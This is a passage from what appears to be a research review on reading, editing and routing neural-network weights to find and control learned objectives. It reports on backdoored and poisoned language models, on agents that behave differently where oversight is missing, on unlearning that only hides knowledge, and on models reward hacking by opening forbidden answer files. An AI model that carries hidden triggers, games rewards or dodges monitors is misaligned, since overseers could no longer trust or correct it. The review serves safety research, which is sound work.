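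Kundu got a different result with Claude Opus 5.5, which picked the sycophantic model in all six runs. It could analyse the weights in Python and had the models' vocabulary, but it did not run either model. Kundu had fine-tuned his own pairs, so the two studies are not directly comparable. His six runs also covered only three pairs, so if both attempts at a pair always give the same answer, guessing would get all three pairs right one time in eight.

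Even a reliable version of this test would be limited, because the question specifies the trait and guarantees that one of the two models has it. An auditor looking for an unknown objective has neither piece of information.

### Reading a game from the first layer

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute spent three days repeating and extending the MIT experiments. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so their answers depended on how the weights were arranged.

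Most of the information came from the first layer. Each network's input is a 10 by 10 grid with separate channels for the agent, moving objects, reward targets and obstacles. If an input is never active during training, its weights receive no gradient and keep their small starting values. A map of weight sizes therefore shows where each kind of object appeared. People can also see these patterns, such as the bottom row where the paddle moves in the Breakout network and the maze in the Pac-Man network.

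Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games not in the original study. In their version of Whac-A-Mole, the agent walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but it described the agent as collecting moles by stepping on them. In another game, the agent is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra correctly described an agent that moves down past hazards to a moving target, but it never mentioned that the target fires the hazards, and it called the game Frogger every time.

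The prompt to Astra also specified which channel held the reward targets, and this revealed much of the agent's objective. A CoinRun agent's objective would be harder to identify from its weights because the coin and the end wall both appeared in every training level. A map of first-layer weights could show both without revealing which one the agent would choose.

### A written network with no connection to the bricks

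Astra can also write a network from scratch. For Breakout, it was given the rules and the game's source code and had to produce 20,486 weights in one reply. In the MIT study, its network scored 517, compared with 25 for a network that the researchers had trained for 500 million steps. The trained network was probably a weak baseline, since another group reports about 679 with a tuned version of the same algorithm. In Goworek and colleagues' three runs, Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307.

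The MIT network has only 815 nonzero weights. Goworek and colleagues gave the weights to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 separately and asked each for an equivalent Python program. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. In the first layer, two units detect the ball's direction and another four compute where it will come down. The second layer moves the paddle to that spot.

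None of these units is connected to the bricks, although breaking bricks is how a player scores. The network's weights contain only a rule for meeting the ball, even if someone watching it play might say it is trying to break bricks. Changing that rule would be easy because each unit has one known function. But the designer put the target into the weights, as with Hopfield and Tank's route-finding network. A network trained on Breakout uses nearly all its weights, and nobody has written down what each one does.

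Writing weights this way works best when a short program can solve the task. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits averaged 49.6% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gets 82.0%, and a trained network of the same size gets 96.7%.

### What happens when the labels move

A language model reading weights might also recognise a familiar training set and fill in the rest from memory. Ahmed (2026) tested this on Claude Opus 5.5 in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, using image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. Claude had no tools and could not run the networks.

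One classifier had learned to sort images from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes. In the usual class order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. Claude recognised the dataset and could see in the last layer's weights that the outputs fell into these two groups. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which left the network's accuracy unchanged.

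Claude found the group at its new position by reading the weights, but it named the classes from memory, in their usual order. It misidentified all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted. For example, it read cars and trucks as deer and horses.

The same thing happened with less familiar data. Claude wrote that networks trained on photographs of fast food had been trained on CIFAR-10. It also mistook a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for an animal classifier and labeled the output for trees "frog".

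Ahmed ran the label test only once, and the prompt invited Claude to name a well-known dataset. Following 125,000 weights by hand may also be too much arithmetic for any reader. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026) summarises a study by Liu and Yang, which found that Astra without tools could reliably read networks of 353 weights but did worse at 3,457.

This kind of guessing would be misleading for objectives. A reader that recognised a CoinRun network might describe it as seeking coins, because the game rewards collecting them.

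### Finding a poisoned model without finding the poison

Goworek and colleagues also tested whether Astra could audit language models from their weights. Astra could read the weight files but not run code. In each test, the researchers gave it two models and told it that one was bad.

The first two tests used models with 190 million weights. The poisoned models wrote gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. The researchers trained one on poisoned examples throughout, and made the other by training a clean model further on them. The remaining tests used adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B. Some made the model always behave maliciously, by lying or running a scam. Others had a backdoor, so the model misbehaved only after a keyword. The last column gives the chance of doing at least as well by guessing, assuming all the runs were independent.

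| What Astra had to pick out | Correct | Chance by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Model poisoned afterwards | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Adapter that is always malicious | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Adapter with a backdoor, high reasoning effort | 13 of 32 | 89% |
| Adapter with a backdoor, extra-high reasoning effort | 17 of 32 | 43% |

Goworek and colleagues accept that 7 out of 10 is not good evidence of better-than-chance performance. The other successes are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the runs reused a few models. All ten runs in the first row compared the same two models, and Astra gave the same reason every time, so choosing a file for any fixed reason would have scored either ten or zero. The 32 runs in the third row used only four adapters, two malicious and two harmless.

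In the first test, Astra based its answer on a real trace of the poisoning. A few rare word-pieces had clearly changed during training in the poisoned model but not in the clean one. Astra took them for the trigger, but the changes probably came from the gibberish, which drew on the whole vocabulary. Astra didn't find the trigger or correctly describe the malicious behaviour in any of these tests. No test used two clean models, so the results don't show how often it would raise a false alarm.

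### Weight Oracles

Training might make language models better at reading weights. Ahmed describes Weight Oracles, language models that other researchers fine-tuned to read raw weights. They were trained in stages of increasing difficulty, and they use ordinary code for the steps of a calculation that involve no weights. They reach up to 99% accuracy on held-out tests of simulating small transformers.

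A Weight Oracle has to follow the calculation all the way through to get the right output. Ahmed saw no sign of Claude doing something similar. Claude mostly reported examining the first and last layers and sampling the ones between.

A language model could simulate a network perfectly without describing what the network pursues. It could predict where a CoinRun agent goes after someone moves the coin, but running the agent would give the same answer. The model would be more useful for auditing if it could identify which situations to test, or describe the agent's target without trying them all.

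### One fault, several repairs

Astra repaired Qwen's looping by editing layers 15 and 19. If the loops came from those layers alone, other successful repairs should have changed the same layers.

Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same model and the same number of practice runs. Claude's edits all acted at the output instead. It rescaled the final activations, which makes the choice of each next word more random, and changed the scores for the word "Wait" and for the marker that ends the model's reasoning. The rescaling alone raised the MATH-500 score from 6.7% to between 20.9% and 22.1%, and produced nearly all the improvement in following instructions.

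In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Astra search three times for a repair that didn't change the final scaling or the output layer. All three repairs were in layer 23, but they were very different from one another.

| Editor | What changed | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, in the MIT study | Layers 15 and 19, 131,072 weights | 40.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, in Kundu's study | Final scaling and the scores for two word-pieces | 51.4 |
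| Astra, Hu and colleagues' first search | Layer 23, 1,023 weights in one column | 29.45 |
| Astra, second search | Layer 23, a rank-one change to 1,037,572 weights | 5.00 |
| Astra, third search | Layer 23, 1,981,083 weights | 27.30 |

*A Bias in Disguise* (2026) gives some support to the MIT location. The edited units write 40–56% more along Astra's chosen direction in answers that loop than in answers that finish. But with a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, Astra's edit rarely ended the loops. The paper's own edit, found by gradient descent, did stop them. Adding Astra's edit to a version of it that changed only 1,398 weights gave no further improvement.

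Astra's direction is therefore connected with looping, but a repair doesn't have to involve it. Loops may be easy to break by editing many different parts of the network, since any change that makes the model more likely to write something different or stop could end one. Hase and colleagues found something similar when editing facts. An edit could succeed at a layer that tracing had not identified.

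### Understanding or search

A successful edit doesn't show that the editor understood the network, because the editor could have tried many changes and kept the best. Hu and colleagues' results contain signs of this. When Astra tried to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at scientific programming, its best candidate raised the score on the practice problems from 11.11% to 50.00%, but the score on new problems stayed at zero. In six of 16 searches, Astra kept the original weights because it couldn't confirm that any edit helped.

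Methods without a language model can also repair Qwen. Oksanen reports that an optimiser by Salloum and Ali beat Astra's repair with fewer runs of the model, but gives no figures. Salloum and Ali designed the optimiser from the published logs of Astra's session, so it may have benefited from what Astra had already worked out. *A Bias in Disguise* reports a repair that took only nine minutes of gradient descent on one processor, using 7,111 of the model's own answers. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) treats the task as a search for a short series of weight changes that improves one score without lowering another by more than a set amount.

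Understanding a network seems to help more when there are few chances to test edits. Oksanen let Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each run 25 simulated evaluations of their edits to a 253-weight network that steers a tractor. Starting with every weight at zero, both wrote a working controller, and their controllers also steered a real tractor. A standard evolutionary search with the same number of evaluations found no working controller. Without simulation, Fable only occasionally succeeded in repairing a trained network.

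Much of that understanding was about steering rather than the network. When Oksanen asked for a repair, one model edited the trained network and the other replaced it with a new controller. Kundu's edited and newly written control networks were all textbook controllers. A language model that knows the textbook solution can write it over a faulty network without finding the fault.

*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) provides better evidence that editors analyse the network itself. The study gave four leading models 16 examples of a simple task, such as finding antonyms, and asked each to make a small language model do the task without examples in its prompt. In 89 of 138 runs, the editor's main strategy was to measure how examples in the prompt shift the small model's activations and then write that shift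 into the weights. The most compact edits took units that were normally almost inactive and made them activate when the prompt had the expected format.

These edits were about as accurate as fine-tuning, but they depended on the prompt's format. When Skianis and Likas reworded the prompt as a question and answer, the accuracy of Fable's edits fell to 13%. A rank-one change found by gradient descent kept 48% accuracy, and putting the examples back in the prompt gave 89%. When the editors were told that four wordings would be scored, average accuracy across those wordings rose from 32% to 78%, though accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%. By the tests in the first section, the compact edits installed something like a habit triggered by a particular prompt.

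More reasoning did not reliably help either. In *IWIBench* (2026), a benchmark for weight editing, increasing the editing model's reasoning from 13,631 to 174,770 tokens improved edits that made a network withhold certain information, but it did not improve the overall score.

### Measuring the editors

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, try to separate analysis from trial and error by counting every time the editor runs the network. Their benchmark has 42 tasks. It scores each edit as

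S = G · e^(−αD) · (1 − 0.1u) · (1 − 0.1c)

where G is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved, D is the loss of other abilities, u is the size of the edit, and c is the share of the computing budget used. The constant α is about 2.23, so a 10% loss of other abilities multiplies the score by 0.8. An edit that made 60% of the possible improvement at that cost would score at most 0.48. The formula covers efficacy and specificity, but it includes no test of persistence.

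| Task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Repairing networks | 0.404 | 0.571 |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Writing networks from zero | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Compressing networks without data | 0.207 | 0.220 |

GPT-6.1-sol did not attempt four of the 13 repair tasks, including those on loops. Runs that the benchmark's checks flagged for possible rule-breaking count as zero until someone reviews them, so the true scores could be higher.

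The editors were weak at repairing language models, and none of their repairs came close to one fitted by gradient descent. They were also poor at distinguishing blocked abilities, like Qwen's mathematics, from missing ones, like Gemma's, and the three Claude models did about as well as chance. Someone trying to redirect an agent would need to know in advance whether an ability is blocked or missing, because an edit can't point the agent at something it can't represent.

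### Copying an edit and rerunning the procedure

In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 for a program that computes an edit, instead of the edit itself. The program p takes a network's weights W and some information I about the task, and returns new weights W′ = p(W, I). To edit another network of the same design, the researchers could either copy the first edit, by adding the same numbers W′ − W to the new network's weights, or rerun the program to compute a new edit from those weights.

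They compared rerunning programs with copying edits on five image classifiers trained from different random starting weights. Ten programs, when rerun, kept between 83% and 110% of their original improvement on average, while copied edits gave almost no improvement.

The three versions of the coin-and-wall network in the first section show why. Subtracting 1 from the output weight of unit 1 removes the coin's influence from the original network. The rerun procedure finds whichever unit responds to the coin and sets its output weight to zero. Each pair of numbers gives the output for a coin alone and for a wall alone.

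| Version | Before the edit | Copied edit | Rerun procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 3 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Units swapped | 2, 3 | 2, 2.5 | 0, 3 |
| Unit 1 rescaled | 2, 3 | 1.8, 3 | 0, 3 |

In the swapped version, the copied edit weakens the wall and does not affect the coin. In the rescaled version, it reaches the right unit but barely changes the output. These three networks behave identically before the edit, whereas separately trained networks usually differ in other ways. The Craftax grafts did not have this problem because the researcher copied weights back into the same agent that the fine-tuned copy had started from.

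A list of weights therefore identifies a location only in one network, or in others that share its starting weights. A description of what to look for can carry over to other networks. One of Li and colleagues' programs makes a classifier more resistant to noisy images. It measures how noise shifts the network's activations and finds units that are nearly idle on clean images. It then rewrites two of these units in each of three blocks to detect the shift and subtract it. The same measurements find such units in each network, even though their positions differ.

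Those measurements find free space for a new skill but don't locate existing skills. Li and colleagues came closest to studying goals with an agent that had learned to go to a named object but never picked anything up. Using eight demonstrations, a program raised the agent's success rate at picking up objects on request from 0% to 98.4%, and the agent still went to objects when asked.

A program that changes an existing objective would need a different measurement. In CoinRun, it would have to observe the agent when the coin and the wall are in different places, and find the weights that make the agent choose the wall. If the program redirected one agent, researchers could run it again on agents trained from different starting weights to see whether it redirected them too.

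## Deciding the location during training

Li and colleagues' programs can find the right units in different networks, but only after training has determined where they are. A developer who controls the training could instead choose in advance which weights will hold a particular piece of learned content.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to do this and tested it on an agent with two goals.

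### Choosing which weights an example can change

In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. Gradient routing limits this:

1. Sort the training examples into groups, and assign each group a region of the network.
2. Run the network on an example as usual, with every region switched on, and compute the loss.
3. While working backwards from the loss to find the gradients, multiply them by a mask that depends on the example's group. A 1 lets the gradient through and a 0 blocks it.
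4. Update the weights with the masked gradients.

Ordinary training finds the gradient at a unit v by adding up what comes back from each unit u that v feeds into. For example i, gradient routing gives each of these connections a factor α:

∂L/∂v = Σ_u α_i(v,u)·(∂L/∂u)·(∂u/∂v)

Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training again.

Suppose a network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, which both start at zero. For a certain kind of input the network outputs w₁ + w₂, and the right output is 4. Ordinary training raises both weights to 2, so deleting either one removes only half of what the network learned. If we route these examples to w₁, so that they change only that weight, w₁ rises to 4 and w₂ stays at 0, and deleting w₁ removes everything the network learned from them.

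Labels are rarely complete, so suppose we recognise only half of these examples. The recognised ones update only w₁, and the others update both weights equally. If the two kinds alternate in small steps, w₁ gains twice as much as w₂, and training stops with w₁ at about 2.67 and w₂ at about 1.33. Deleting w₁ then leaves a third of the answer. That is still better than discarding the recognised examples and training on the rest, which would teach the network the whole answer. Routing helps because w₁ also supplies part of the answer on unrecognised examples, which leaves less error for w₂ to correct. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

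They first tried routing on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. This one compressed each image of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and 5–9 to the last 16, and added a penalty that kept the numbers small. A separate network that saw only the last 16 numbers learned to rebuild 5–9, but it produced nearly the same image for every 0–4. Leaving 0–4 out of training would not have achieved this, since autoencoders trained on half of the digits still encode the other half well.

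### Two goals in two modules

Cloud and colleagues then trained an agent on a 5 by 5 grid containing a diamond and a ghost in random places. An episode ends when the agent reaches either one or has taken 32 steps. They wanted the agent to go to the diamond and not the ghost, but they made this hard to specify with a reward. Each square is "under oversight" with probability p. If the agent reaches the diamond or the ghost on a square that isn't under oversight, the training signal doesn't show which of the two it reached. The agent can see which squares are under oversight, so it can learn to behave differently where there is none.

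The agent has a diamond module, a ghost module and a gate. All three receive the whole grid, and the gate outputs a number g between 0 and 1. The modules' outputs are combined as

g·(diamond module) + (1 − g)·(ghost module)

and a final layer turns the result into probabilities for the four moves.

Cloud and colleagues rewarded this agent for reaching either square. When they knew which square it had reached, they used the episode to update only the matching module and trained the gate to select it. They compared this agent with two agents that each had a single module and no gate. The table gives the reward for each outcome.

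| Outcome | Gradient routing | Naive training | Data filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, under oversight | 1, updates the diamond module | 1 | 1 |
| Ghost, under oversight | 1, updates the ghost module | −1 | −1 |
| Either, not under oversight | 1, updates both modules | 1 | Episode discarded |
| Neither | 0, updates both modules | 0 | 0 |

After 20,000 training steps, they fixed g at 1, which removes the ghost module's influence, and tested the agent on 512 random grids. A diamond now scored 1 and a ghost −1, with lower scores for longer routes.

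The diamond module did better than both baselines when oversight was scarce, and it learned something useful even at 1% oversight. At 5%, it performed about as well as the baselines did with six times as much oversight.

Naive training taught the agent to avoid ghosts under oversight and to go to unwatched ghosts whenever they were closer than the diamond. This is close to the best policy for its reward. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.97, an unwatched ghost two steps away is worth 0.94 and a diamond four steps away is worth 0.89. With data filtering, the agent never learned to take the shortest path to the diamond when oversight was below 40%, however long it trained. This happened because filtering discards many successful episodes but keeps every episode in which the agent reaches nothing, which badly skews the training data.

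A third baseline had access to every outcome, which the experiment's rules did not allow, but it trained on only a fraction p of the episodes. At 10% oversight, it needed three to four times as many steps to match the routed agent, though with enough time it exceeded the routed agent's average return by about 0.2. The routed agent almost never headed for a ghost, but it would walk into one that lay on the shortest path to the diamond.

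The design needed both routing and a working gate. The modules didn't specialise reliably without routing. When routing was used without a working gate, they specialised early in training, but on average this specialisation then faded.

This is the clearest case so far of researchers choosing where an objective is located. Reaching the diamond and reaching the ghost require different moves, and removing one known set of weights determines which the agent goes to. The change also holds on new grids and on squares without oversight, where the unedited agent would pursue either. Cloud and colleagues didn't test whether it would last through further training.

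An agent like the one in CoinRun may not need routing, since moving the coin in a few training levels already helped greatly. Routing is more useful when the agent can tell which situations the developer can check, because the agent can then satisfy the reward there and pursue something else elsewhere.

### Removing an ability or removing an inclination

The ghost module contains everything the agent needs to reach a ghost, including the ability to recognise it and find a route. Cloud and colleagues call these abilities capabilities. They use "disposition" for the processing that decides which capability to act on. For example, if an agent knows the way to two squares, its disposition is the processing that picks one. A learned objective, as we define it, is closer to a disposition than to a capability.

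Their experiment doesn't show whether they removed the agent's ability to recognise ghosts or its interest in them. The edited agent walks into ghosts that are in its way, which we would expect in either case. Hilton and colleagues' buzzsaw edits left the same ambiguity.

The distinction matters more when good and bad behaviour need the same abilities. A security researcher and a criminal hacker know much the same things, so a developer can't delete the hacker's skills without damaging the researcher's. Cloud and colleagues speculate that the disposition to hack would be easier to localise, but they see two problems with deleting it. First, the rest of the network would have to act in situations that the deleted part used to handle, where it may have had little practice. Their own grid was small enough for the diamond module to manage alone. Second, ordinary retraining could fix the lack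 of practice, but it could also bring the disposition back.

### Routing knowledge in language models

The language-model experiments concern knowledge, which a developer can remove by deleting a region of the network and then repairing the rest. In one, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 700 million weights and routed 20 word-pieces related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these units raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on general text. A short period of general training repaired most of the damage. After the researchers retrained the model on two virology texts, its virology loss was still 0.18 above the original, compared with 0.03 for general text. The gap was almost as large when they excluded the 20 routed word-pieces from the loss, so the region held more than those.

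Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and called the new version selective gradient masking (SGTM). It treats three kinds of data differently:

- Text that a classifier labels as unwanted updates only the weights set aside for it.
- Text that is clearly harmless runs through the network with those weights switched off, so the network learns to work without them.
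- The remaining text trains the whole network as usual.

At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

To measure the effect of missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million word-pieces, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 word-pieces, so less than 1% of the information had leaked into the other weights. With up to 40% unlabelled, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2%. Leakage was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million weights. Unlabelled Spanish also mainly updated the reserved weights, which is direct evidence of absorption.

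They then tried to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general performance, the SGTM model performed worse on biology than either of these. SGTM probably removed more biology than leaving out only the biology articles did because articles on other subjects contain some biology, which SGTM can partly absorb into the reserved weights.

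The drawback was slightly worse general performance, equivalent to losing 5% or 6% of the training compute (Shilov and colleagues give both figures). Filtering did not have this drawback, because the compute it saved was used to train on other subjects.

### Why deleted knowledge comes back

Most attempts to remove knowledge start from a finished model and train it to stop giving answers that reveal that knowledge. The model can learn to do this while still storing the knowledge in its weights. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) introduces a test for whether the knowledge has been removed or only hidden.

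They chose facts that don't help anyone guess each other, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and used three methods to make Llama 3 8B unlearn them. They retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. Retraining couldn't teach the model the other 157, so any it got right beyond guessing must still have been in the weights. For facts from the model's original training, accuracy returned to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. (Guo and colleagues tested their edits to facts about athletes in much the same way.)

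The model had apparently learned a general habit of withholding these answers, and retraining it on some of them removed the habit for all of them. To show that this can happen, Deeb and Roger built a model that certainly still contained the information. They taught it invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then trained it to hide some of them by changing only the second half. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%. Retraining on some of those birthdays quickly brought it back to 83%.

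Facts added by fine-tuning were easier to remove. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays in the usual way and then made it unlearn them, two of the three methods left accuracy below 35% after retraining, compared with 31.2% for a model that had never seen the birthdays. Most of the hidden behaviours in the auditing experiments also came from fine-tuning, so removing one of them may be a poor guide to removing an objective that developed over a whole training run.

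Shilov and colleagues compared how long the loss of biology knowledge lasted by retraining each model on half biology text and half other text, until it knew as much biology as a model trained on all the data. RMU, one of the methods Deeb and Roger tested, scrambles an already trained model's activations on unwanted subjects.

| How the model lost its biology | Retraining steps | Biology word-pieces seen |
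|---|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Leaving out related subjects too | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Deeb and Roger object to tests of this kind because a number of steps means little without a comparison, which the filtered models provide here. The SGTM model took as long to relearn biology as a model that had seen hardly any took to learn it, which suggests that little was left to recover. Part of the delay could reflect the SGTM model's slightly worse general ability, so Shilov and colleagues also retrained filtered models that they had stopped early, at the same level of general performance. In this comparison, the SGTM model was eventually no slower to relearn biology than the model trained without biology articles.

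A similar test for objectives would remove a goal from an agent, retrain the agent to pursue that goal in a few kinds of level, and check whether the goal also returns in very different levels. The test would need a control agent that had never had the goal but received the same retraining, because the retraining alone might generalise to those levels.

### Networks with very few connections

Routing requires someone to decide in advance what to separate. Another approach is to make the whole network easier to take apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models on Python code. After each training step, they set most of the weights to zero, keeping only the largest in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

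They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it when they froze everything else at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting the circuits severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

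The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit detects an opening mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head later finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text. But the circuit isn't fully specialised, because its main components also have 41 connections to the rest of the network.

Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict a mistake. One model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. A long enough list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets, and tests confirmed this. Long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability.

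Sparse models avoid part of the problem with individual weights that the coin-and-wall network illustrated. Rescaling a unit changes the sizes of its nonzero weights but leaves zero weights at zero, so it doesn't affect which units are connected. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted one at a time, a much larger share than in ordinary models.

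Sparse training sacrifices much more capability than SGTM. For a model of a given size, removing more connections makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger improves both, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable systems. They suggest training a sparse model to imitate a large one on a narrow range of important behaviour, such as goal-seeking. The circuits they have explained so far are for small programming skills.

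### Rewarding a model for how it reaches an answer

Developers can also use what they know about a network's internals to change what it learns, without deciding where in the network that learning happens. In September 2026, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* described probes that detect reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating. In November, the company reported using such a probe during training, an experiment Booth describes in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*.

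Goodfire gave models mathematics puzzles along with a file containing the answers, and told them not to open it. Models rewarded only for correct answers learned to open the file almost every time. Models that were also penalised whenever the probe detected reward hacking almost never opened it. Goodfire then gave the models chess problems. The model trained without the penalty looked at the answers 99% of the time, and the one trained with it did so less than 1% of the time.

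This is evidence about more than knowledge, because the models had to choose between obeying an instruction and getting a better score. The result also doesn't depend on trusting the probe, since anyone can check whether a model opened a file. But both tests offered the same way to cheat, so a model that had only learned to leave answer files alone would pass both and might still tamper with the program that grades its work.

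The penalty depends on activations, and training can lower it by changing any of the weights. Goodfire therefore gets a model that cheats less, but not a particular set of weights responsible for the change. The model might also learn to cheat in a way the probe doesn't detect, so some researchers avoid training on internal signals. According to Booth, Goodfire researcher Thomas Fel says that recalibrating the probe could sometimes recover a signal that had changed. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, which applied the same idea to made-up statements, reports that its probe still worked as a monitor after training. The models in the cheating experiment were about 1/300th the size of the leading systems, so it isn't known whether either result would hold for larger models.

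A probe could also supply the labels that gradient routing needs. Training would reward every correct answer, but the episodes that the probe flags would update only a reserved module, which the developer would delete afterwards. Through absorption, the module might also take in some of the cheating that the probe missed. But if a model cheats almost every time, the rest of the network gets little practice at solving the problems honestly and may be unable to do so once the module is gone. Cloud and colleagues foresaw the same difficulty for dispositions.
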